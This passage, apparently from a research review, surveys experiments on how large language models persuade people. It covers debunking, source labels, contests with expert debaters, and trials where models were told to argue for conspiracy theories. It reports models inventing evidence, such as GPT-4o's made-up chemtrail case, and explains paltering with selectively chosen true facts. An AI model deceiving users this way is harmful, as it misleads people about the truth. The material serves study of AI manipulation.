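This seems to conflict with *Just the facts*, where a model without evidence had very little effect. But Meyer and colleagues compared ratings before and after, and describe no group that rated a theory twice with nothing in between. They also picked theories that participants had rated at least 6 out of 10, so some ratings would probably have fallen anyway. Even people who listed only reasons *for* their theory became less sure of it. This may be because they found they had less to say than they expected, or because their ratings would have fallen anyway.

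A fourth group considered their doubts about harmless claims about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their belief in those claims fell about as much. This kind of reflection draws only on a person's own reasons, and Meyer and colleagues say it respects autonomy and avoids manipulation. But it seems to lower confidence in whatever belief the questioner picks. They acknowledge that someone could use the same chatbot to weaken true beliefs without having it say anything false.

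Participants with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies behind events, who might need the method most, showed no significant change with or without the chatbot.

### Changing who is speaking

If reasons are what change people's minds, the same reasons should persuade about equally well whoever gives them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. Of these, 506 described a conspiracy theory and 449 some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Everyone had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others with an "expert", and separately varied whether the model wrote in a human-sounding style.

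Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. On average, belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. The team also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. It favored the explanation without any effects of label or style by more than 500,000 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence against any single effect, because the alternative included six of them, including interactions among label, style and type of belief. If the evidence were split evenly, the odds against each effect would be only about 9 to 1.

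Some participants didn't believe the label. In their closing comments, 45 percent of the expert group clearly described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Beliefs changed by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5 percent versus 42.7 percent), but the result held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that no one who dropped out had changed their beliefs.

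A bigger limitation is that many people respect both experts and AI systems. If participants had deferred equally to each, the results would have looked the same.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) gave the AI less imposing human identities. Their 554 British and American participants disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. The researchers told one group that they would talk with a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. This group actually talked with Claude Sonnet 4, which replied with artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and the study was open only during office hours. A second group knew they were talking with an AI, which wrote in the same human-sounding style.

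Belief fell 13.8 points more than in the control group when people thought their partner was human, but only 7.9 points more when they knew it was an AI. The team had expected the AI label to help, partly because people might feel less judged by a machine. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gap in belief change. But they gave this rating after the conversation, so they may have thought their partner neutral because they had found the arguments convincing.

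There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left that group with the most trusting participants. The supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* also reprints instructions for the model to keep its messages as short as possible and "dial down" the amount of information. With less information to judge, people may have relied more on who was speaking. An AI that makes spelling mistakes may also just seem like a bad AI.

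In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave some participants a reason to distrust the model. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that trade deficits reduce a country's wealth. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

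The stronger warning reduced the effect by 28 percent, with an interval from 16 to 40 percent. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, 22 percent of those who saw this warning completely reversed their view, compared with 34 percent of those who saw no warning. The warned participants stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

Discounting a biased source is sensible, and most of the effect survived, so the result is consistent with people weighing both an argument and its source. But Democrats and Republicans both discounted the same model after reading opposite warnings about it, which is less sensible. At least one of those warnings must have been misleading, and it still made people less receptive to good arguments.

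### A contest with expert humans

Until recently, models seemed to be about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. But seven of the comparisons used single written messages, five of them under 200 words, which left a model little room to say more than a person could.

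*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave the models more room to argue and much stronger opponents. Participants rated one of 10 British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. The models used the information prompt from the trials on 707 positions. All the human persuaders except the ordinary laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

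| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

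The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues. The coaching tool let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their 1.0 point gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

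The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The AI's advantage extended beyond opinions to donations. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person, while Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised 21.3 pence more.

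### Better evidence or mere volume

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower, but their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can deliver.

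It is less clear why more information persuades more. Each claim may add a little weight, in which case people are responding to a better-supported argument. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person, who would still be responding to a reason. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims in it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention all three possibilities and say their data can't distinguish between them.

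Some of their findings do suggest that people weren't examining the claims closely. The total number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. Participants barely noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. In the earlier trials on 707 positions, inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing to persuasion, but in this contest accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with it.

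Speed could matter too, since long messages that arrive instantly leave people less time to think of objections. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the reported figures, the coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as a slowed-down AI that made about 12. When the researchers compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, with the slower AI included, the humans were 1.4 points ahead, just short of statistical significance. The debaters may have chosen their claims better.

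Volume also seems less important for conspiracy theories, where a concise model still changed people's beliefs. Someone may believe a theory because of a video and a news story, and good answers to those may be enough to change their mind, whereas support for a policy usually depends on many considerations. Consistent with this, the trials on the attack on Trump and the Kirk assassination found that a conversation that addressed people's own evidence worked better than a list of 15 facts.

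A direct test would give some people the dozen strongest points for a policy and others the same dozen plus 25 true but trivial ones. Someone weighing the reasons should be persuaded hardly any more by the longer list, and might even wonder why the persuader needed the trivial points. If the longer list persuaded people much more, they would be responding to the number of points.

### Trust in AI

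In the 2024 debunking study, people with more trust in generative AI or in institutions changed their beliefs more. Costello and colleagues estimated that even people with minimal trust in AI typically changed their beliefs by about 10 points, though these figures predate the correction to the dataset.

Trust had a similar role in the 2026 trials, in which a model argued either for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. Of the many personal characteristics Costello and colleagues examined, attitudes toward AI best predicted belief change. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. This figure appears to refer to the total swing, the distance between where a person would end up after hearing the case for the theory and after hearing the case against it. The researchers estimated that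 the swing was 39.1 points among the quarter of people who were easiest to persuade and 17.5 among the quarter who were hardest.

This might look like deference, but a careful reasoner would show the same pattern. Suppose that a fact, if true, should lower someone's belief in a theory from 80 to 50. A person who is 90 percent sure that the model has the fact right, and would otherwise stay at 80, should end up at

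0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 53.

A person who is only 60 percent sure of the model's facts should move 18 points and end up at 62, while someone who is 90 percent sure should move 27 points, even though both understand the argument equally well. By the same arithmetic, a warning of bias would reduce the effect by 28 percent if it lowered people's confidence in the facts from 90 to 65 percent.

If people deferred blindly to a model they trusted, its bare verdict would persuade them as well as an argument does. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found more or less this result for moral dilemmas. Conspiracy theories are evidently different. In the version of *Just the facts* without counterevidence, participants talked to the same model and presumably trusted it just as much, but the conversation had no detectable effect on their beliefs.

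The effects of reasons and trust are still hard to separate, since offering reasons can make a source seem trustworthy. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a small study of moral judgments, argues that an AI's justifications encourage people to see it as purely rational and unbiased, and so create "a deceptive sense of objectivity". If so, people might defer to a model because it gives reasons, while paying little attention to what the reasons are.

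Whether the trust is reasonable depends on what people base it on. In the 2026 trials, the swing was 4.2 points smaller among frequent users of AI and slightly smaller among more educated people. Frequent users have presumably seen models make mistakes, so their caution looks reasonable. But trust gave the model extra influence whichever side it took, so it can't have helped people notice when the model was wrong. These participants were trusting a model that argued for whichever side the researchers had assigned, unlike a patient whose doctor follows the clinical trials.

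### Do people understand what persuaded them?

Hardly any trials test this. Several ask participants how much they feel they learned, which is a poor substitute. In the contest with expert humans, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with that feeling as accurate ones.

The closest thing to a test is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025). Over four weeks, participants judged possible misinformation both with an AI's help and on their own. Their accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with the AI. But by the fourth week, their accuracy at judging new items alone right after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points. Their performance before each session didn't change significantly. The decline was mainly in recognizing fake items, and the researchers suspect that people who had learned to rely on the AI became less vigilant.

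People who understood why the AI had rejected one item should have become a little better at judging similar ones, or at least no worse. The result is therefore discouraging, but it concerns a general skill rather than the reasons for any particular belief. Someone can understand why a photograph of a flood is fake and still believe an invented quotation.

The missing experiment would compare people who heard an argument with people who heard only its conclusion. The participants could be people who believe that Princess Diana was murdered so that Prince Charles could remarry. One group would discuss the theory with a model, while the same model would tell the other group only that the theory is false. A week later, both groups would explain their current view in writing, without the model. Graders would score the explanations without knowing which group each person was in.

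Participants could then compare two new cases in which a man's wife died in an accident. One man remarried eight days later, and the other waited eight years. Anyone who understood the model's point about the date of Charles's second wedding should find the first man more suspicious, even if neither case proves anything.

The researchers could also retract one of the model's claims and see how the person's belief changes. Someone who understood the argument would become less sure if the argument depended on that claim, and would hardly change their mind if the claim was incidental. Someone who had simply accepted the conclusion would have no good way to tell whether the claim mattered, and would probably respond in much the same way in either case.

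In one of the 2026 trials, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Raters scored which side each post took. They could now score the same posts for whether they give reasons and whether those reasons support the conclusion.

### What this means for the reasons and grasp tests

There is fairly strong evidence that reasons cause much of the change in people's beliefs about conspiracy theories. Conversations without counterevidence changed beliefs little, and the effect persisted when the model was labeled as an AI and when its supposed identity was changed. The evidence is weaker for policies, where people may be responding partly to the number of claims, and weaker still for moral advice, where adding reasons made little or no difference. Trust affects how far people move, but that alone doesn't make a change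 unearned, because a reason should count for more when its premises are more likely to be true.

The trials provide almost no evidence on whether people understand the arguments that changed their minds. A person whose rating falls from 80 to 65 may be able to explain exactly why, or may remember only that the AI had a good answer. Some participants can surely explain the change, but no one has counted them, and the one study of how people later judge new items on their own gives little reason to assume they are the majority.

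## Trials in which the model argues for falsehoods

Researchers can test whether a change of belief depends on the truth by having the same model argue for true and false claims with similar people. In 2026, Costello and colleagues did this with 3,996 Americans across four studies to find out whether a model can talk people into conspiracy theories as easily as out of them. They call arguing against a theory "debunking" and arguing for one "bunking".

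### The same conversation in both directions

Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for both believing and doubting it. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly decided whether the model would argue for or against it. Believers and skeptics differ in many other ways, so starting with undecided people makes the comparison fairer. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true, so debunking nearly always moved people toward the truth.

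The first study used a version of GPT-4o from which the research organization FAR.AI had removed almost all safeguards. The prompt told it to argue as a confident expert, persist when the participant changed the subject, and invent evidence if necessary. The prompt was the same for both groups except for the side it named. Belief started at 55 on average. Bunking raised it by 13.6 points (interval 12.2 to 15.1) and debunking lowered it by 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1). The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

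The second study repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o and found that OpenAI's usual safeguards made no detectable difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to, and belief rose by 11.9 points, compared with a fall of 12.9 after debunking. One participant began 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails") to control people's behavior. GPT-4o agreed and supplied made-up evidence. By the end, the participant's rating had risen to 99, and they were writing that people needed to stand up to those in power.

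Debunking had one apparent advantage over bunking: it produced more very large changes. In the first study, 16 percent of the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of the bunking group. Some of this gap may come from the scale, because people who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points and people who started below 40 could not fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so the limit on rising probably affected more people.

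In the first two studies, participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking model's, and their trust in AI increased slightly more after talking to the misleading model. However, when the researchers pooled all four studies and counted only conversations in which the model argued its assigned side, the ratings favored debunking by 0.23 SD. Because these results conflict, people's impression of a model seems to be a poor guide to whether it is misleading them.

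Bunking was easy to reverse. After the experiment, participants read that the AI might have lied to them, and then a second model rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. The participant who had become almost certain about chemtrails ended at 10. But the conditions were very favorable, because the correction came within minutes, from a model that had the whole conversation and the first model's instructions. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would have to find out on their own.

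### Restricting the model to accurate claims

The third study added a truth constraint. The researchers withdrew the standard GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". They also had a model with web access rate the accuracy of the claims in all three studies. The table counts a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims, bunking | False claims, debunking | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall in belief after debunking |
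|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.55 | 10.98 |

The constraint removed nearly two-thirds of the bunking effect and left debunking about as effective as before. It weakened bunking in two ways. In about 15 percent of the bunking conversations, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o did argue for the theory, but its effect was 64 percent of what it had been without the constraint. These figures imply that the two mechanisms contributed about equally.

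Costello and colleagues didn't preregister this study separately, and they call its results exploratory, but the difference is large and shows that a persuasive effect can depend on whether the case is true. However, this dependence comes almost entirely from the model. The participants were the same kind of people as in the first two studies, whose participants had moved about equally far in either direction. The model in this study had trouble making a case for something false, and an operator could remove that difficulty by deleting a sentence from the system prompt.

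### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the constraint, bunking raised belief by 4.55 points on average. Most of the model's claims in all three studies were accurate, and even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. In these conversations the model seems to have relied heavily on paltering, as the tram campaign's chatbot did.

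A model can easily mislead people about chemtrails using only true statements. It could point out that the US Army sprayed a chemical over St. Louis during the Cold War without telling the residents, that governments pay for aircraft to seed clouds, and that some aircraft trails vanish within seconds while others last for hours. But the Army's spraying was a different program from the one alleged, cloud seeding is public knowledge, and trails last longer in cold, humid air. To a person who knows none of that, all three facts seem to support the chemtrail theory.

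A simplified calculation shows how far selective use of true facts can move someone. Suppose there are ten independent facts about a theory, of which three each double the odds that it is true and seven each halve them. A person who starts at 50 percent and hears all ten should multiply the odds by 2³ × (½)⁷ = 1/16 and end up at about 6 percent. If they hear only the three favorable facts and take them as a fair sample, they multiply the odds by 8 and end up at 89 percent. They weighed each fact they heard correctly, and a fact-checker would find no false claim.

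Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth (whether each claim is accurate) and global truth (whether the conclusion is accurate). Instructing a model to use accurate claims addresses only local truth. To address global truth, the model has to consider whether the theory is true before agreeing to argue for it.

### Four newer models

The fourth study suggests that a model can do this. The researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models, all among the most capable at the time and with their developers' usual safeguards in place. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence. Debunking lowered belief by 17.1 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 25.3 with Gemini 3 Pro and 18.5 with Grok 4. The results for bunking varied much more.

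| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of cases and declined in another 15.6 percent. People it was supposed to persuade of a theory ended up believing the theory less. The model's resistance went further than the truth constraint, and no operator had asked for it. The other three models also had safeguards, but these rarely stopped them from promoting the theories.

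Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, yet it was at least as persuasive. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about how lying affects persuasion, but a model evidently doesn't need to invent more evidence to be as persuasive. The result also fits the British trials, where pushing models to supply more facts made them less accurate and the least accurate model wasn't the most persuasive.

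Participants in this study also said how likely they were to share the mock social media posts they wrote before and after the conversation. On this measure, the truth did have a clear advantage. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. That share did not clearly change with Gemini and fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2.

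Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The result also counts against the idea that participants were only trying to please the researchers, since someone doing that would have adjusted their post along with their rating. Some participants may also not have made the new belief fully their own. A person who rates a theory at 75 but won't endorse it publicly may sense that they couldn't defend it if a friend objected. But some people avoid posting even about things they are sure of, and the researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons.

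### Quiz questions with right answers

Undecided people usually don't know much about their conspiracy theory, which limits their chances of catching a false argument. Quiz questions let researchers test people who know more. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid participants to answer ten two-choice questions correctly. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. These participants knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

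People working alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. Accuracy was 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, changed accuracy less, to 78.0 percent when they argued for the right answer and 62.4 percent when they argued for the wrong one.

Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 points when it argued for right ones. But truthful persuasion had far fewer answers to improve, because people working alone were wrong only 29.8 percent of the time. It corrected about 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while deceptive persuasion spoiled about 22 percent of those that would have been right (15.1 ÷ 70.2). By this measure, people were about half as likely to be swayed by false arguments as by true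 ones.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a smaller advantage for true claims with harder questions about science, logic and probability. Across four experiments, models persuaded 81 percent of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for the right answer and 71 percent when arguing for the wrong one. The gap was about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50 percent confident in their answer and about 17 points among those who had been 90 percent confident, mostly because people who were right were much harder to persuade when they were confident.

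This helps to explain the conspiracy results. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and whether a claim is true makes the least difference to how far such people are persuaded. People can test what a model writes against what they already know, so those who know little have little to test it with, although they have the most to learn.

Argument does seem to help people more than a bare verdict. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants only a one-line hint that a certain answer was correct. Among participants who never learned whether the advice was good, hints on the early questions persuaded 25 percent of those who disagreed when the answer was right and 32 percent when it was wrong, while conversations persuaded 81 percent and 48 percent. So the conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as we would expect on the reasons reading.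 But the difference wasn't detectable on the first question, and the conversations were also much better than hints at persuading people of wrong answers.

Participants in the same experiment struggled to learn that a model was unreliable. At the end, the model tried to talk them out of the correct answer they had been surest of. It succeeded 48 percent of the time if it had been wrong on all four earlier questions and 38 percent if it had been right on all four, a difference well within chance. The model's record mattered only when participants saw the correct answer after each question. It then succeeded 21 percent of the time if it had been wrong on all four and 67 percent if it had been right. People rarely get such feedback when the subject is a conspiracy theory or a disputed policy. Liu and colleagues' participants did become warier of deceptive arguments as the quiz went on, by about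 1.6 percentage points per question, perhaps because they knew enough answers to recognize some of those arguments as false.

When models were free to lie, they rarely relied on paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Only 51 of Jones and colleagues' 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. Paltering would be harder to police than lying, though, since the two human raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they coded.

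An older experiment with GPT-3 separated the effect of a false label from that of a false explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated news headlines or trivia from 1 to 5 before and after an AI labeled them true or false. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32. The explanations were less persuasive when the conclusion didn't follow from them, so people were checking the logic to some extent, but they found the premises harder to check.

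The title's comparison with honest AI is less well supported. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, but people who had already rated a headline correctly had little room to improve. The researchers also hadn't preregistered that comparison.

### When the model is simply wrong

In all of these experiments, someone told the model which side to argue. Models also make false claims by mistake, without any such instruction, because their training data were wrong or out of date or because they filled a gap with something plausible. Gemini's false claim that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered is a likely example.

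A truth constraint can prevent only the false claims that the model can identify as false, so it does nothing about errors of this kind. If GPT-4o represents a claim as true, an instruction to be accurate won't make it leave the claim out, and may make it assert the claim more firmly. Under the constraint, 4.0 percent of its debunking claims were still false. With about a dozen checkable claims per conversation, that averages roughly one false claim in every two conversations, although the automated fact-checker will also have made some mistakes.

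People can also easily mistake a falsehood for the truth, as an example item in Danry and colleagues' paper shows. The paper classes the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange. The researchers had each checked the explanations independently, after instruction from a professional fact-checker. Even under the strictest truth constraint, a model with the same belief would have rejected the correct explanation and sincerely defended the wrong one.

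Sincere errors may also be more convincing than lies. When models argued for wrong answers in Jones and colleagues' experiments, they abandoned their position in 8.0 percent of conversations, compared with one conversation in 1,467 when they argued for right answers. People could sometimes get the model to concede by pushing back, but it would presumably have held firm if it had represented the wrong answer as right. The researchers also assigned answers for human participants to argue for. On the last question, participants arguing for a wrong answer succeeded 26 percent of the time if they had originally chosen the right answer, and 43 percent if they had originally chosen the wrong answer they were defending. The numbers are small, but people seem to defend a falsehood better when they believe it.

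Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied errors that a model makes without being told to. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model live, and in a replication, the researchers showed participants wrong answers prepared in advance.

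In the first experiment, people with access to the model declined to answer 6 percent of the questions, compared with 36 percent for people without AI. In a later experiment, access to the model cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When people were paid 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the model less and their accuracy rose to 17 percent, about half that of people with the same incentives and no AI.

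The researchers picked questions that the model would fail, so these figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in general. The model also didn't argue with anyone at length. But the experiments do show that a sincere error can replace a perfectly good "I don't know" with a confident mistake. Most belief scales can't measure this change properly, because a person who moves from 50 to 80 on a false claim has lost their doubt as well as some accuracy.

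### When persuasion makes people more accurate

Whether all this persuasion leaves people better informed depends on how often the model is right and how often they would have been right without it. Take a question with two possible answers. Suppose the model argues for the right answer with probability *m*, and the user would choose it alone with probability *u*, independently of the model. There are two ways for them to disagree:

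- the model is right and the user is wrong, with probability *m*(1 − *u*), which is an opening for correction;
- the model is wrong and the user is right, with probability (1 − *m*)*u*, which is an opening for corruption.

If users yield to the model with the same probability *y* in both cases, the change in their average accuracy is

*y* × [*m*(1 − *u*) − (1 − *m*)*u*] = *y*(*m* − *u*).

Persuasion therefore raises accuracy only if *m* is greater than *u*. Making the model more persuasive increases *y*, which makes the benefit or harm larger but doesn't change one into the other.

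Suppose a user is right 80 percent of the time and a model is right 95 percent of the time. The model then has a chance to correct the user in 19 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.20) and to mislead them in 4 percent (0.05 × 0.80). If the user yields half the time, their accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points. If the model is right only 60 percent of the time, those chances become 12 and 32 percent, and the same user's accuracy falls by 10 points.

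The difference between the openings is *m* − *u* even without the assumption of independence. If model and user tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, so both openings shrink. The difference stays the same because the cases in which both are right count equally toward *m* and *u* and cancel out.

The quiz experiments suggest that people yield less often to false arguments. If they do so with probability *ky*, where *k* is less than 1, persuasion raises accuracy when

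*m*/(1 − *m*) > *k* × *u*/(1 − *u*).

A user who is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. If *k* is 0.5, the model helps as long as its odds are better than 2 to 1, which means being right more than two-thirds of the time. The table assumes that this user yields to half of all true arguments.

| Model is right | Opening for correction | Opening for corruption | Change in accuracy, *k* = 1 | Change in accuracy, *k* = 0.5 |
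|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 4% | +7.5 points | +8.5 points |
| 75% | 15% | 20% | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 60% | 12% | 32% | −10 | −2 |

Discernment protects people most in the middle row, where the model is slightly worse than they are. It adds little when the model is excellent, and it isn't enough to protect them when the model is poor.

Liu and colleagues' results with Claude imply a *k* of about 0.5, a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 implies about 0.7, and Jones and colleagues' overall figures imply nearly 0.9. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two best candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the advice was right three times in four, people followed 68 to 77 percent of the correct advice and 56 to 65 percent of the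 incorrect advice. Both sets of figures include people who would have chosen the suggested answer anyway, so they measure yielding only roughly. Expertise helps somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when a question about tutoring came with a wrong AI label, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and online survey participants 76 percent.

On many common misconceptions, *m* is well above *u*. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that four models endorsed 8 to 24 percent of a set of myths when asked neutrally, compared with 51 and 63 percent in studies of people. If a model rejects 92 percent of such myths and a person rejects 49 percent, there is an opening for correction on 47 percent of them and for corruption on 4 percent, which is close to the best case for letting models argue with people.

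But *m* has to describe the question at hand, because an average over many questions can hide large differences between them. For the film details in Marcoccia and colleagues' study, *m* was close to zero. It can also depend on the user. In the study of myths, the models endorsed more myths when the prompt appeared to come from someone who believed them, so a model may be least reliable with the people who most need correcting. When an operator picks the side, *m* is how often the operator wants people to believe the truth, regardless of what the model can work out.

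### Mistakes that everyone shares

The formula counts only average accuracy, so it treats a thousand different mistakes like one mistake made a thousand times, though the two are very different for a society. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, about ten will be wrong and the majority will almost certainly be right. If they all rely on one model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, average accuracy is still 90 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 101 are wrong.

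A shared error is also harder to discover. When errors are scattered, a person who is wrong and asks two neighbors has a 99 percent chance of hearing the right answer from at least one of them. If everyone has consulted the same model, the neighbors will only confirm the mistake. A small example appears in Jones and colleagues' transcripts, where one question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth reduced to the same size is smoother. The model repeatedly overstated, across conversations, how tall Mount Everest would be at that scale, in one case giving 0.15 millimeters instead of about 0.04. The model was allowed to invent evidence, so the error may have been partly deliberate, but it was arguing for the correct answer and had no need to invent any. Human persuaders made errors far more often when arguing for correct answers, but their errors varied widely.

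Consulting a second model helps less than it should, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones seem to become more alike.

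*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much the same in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors that correlate at *r* and average out to zero over many questions, the typical error of their combined forecast is

√[(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*]

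times that of one forecaster. Averaging three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 therefore cuts the typical error by about 32 percent. Averaging the three models cuts it by only 8 percent, and adding any number of similar models could never cut it by more than about 12.

This is a problem for one obvious remedy, having a second model check the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks an answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A checker that searches the web, like the one Costello and colleagues used, has evidence beyond its training, which should help unless the mistake is also common on the web.

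One advantage of shared errors is that a developer can fix them for all future users at once by correcting the model, whereas scattered misunderstandings have to be corrected one by one. But somebody has to notice the error first, and that will usually be a person who learned about the subject in some other way and was confident enough not to be talked out of what they knew.

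## Follow-up surveys weeks and months later

Most of the effects in these trials come from ratings people gave within minutes of the conversation. Several teams questioned the same people again days, weeks or months later. Their results range from no detectable loss of the initial effect to almost complete loss.

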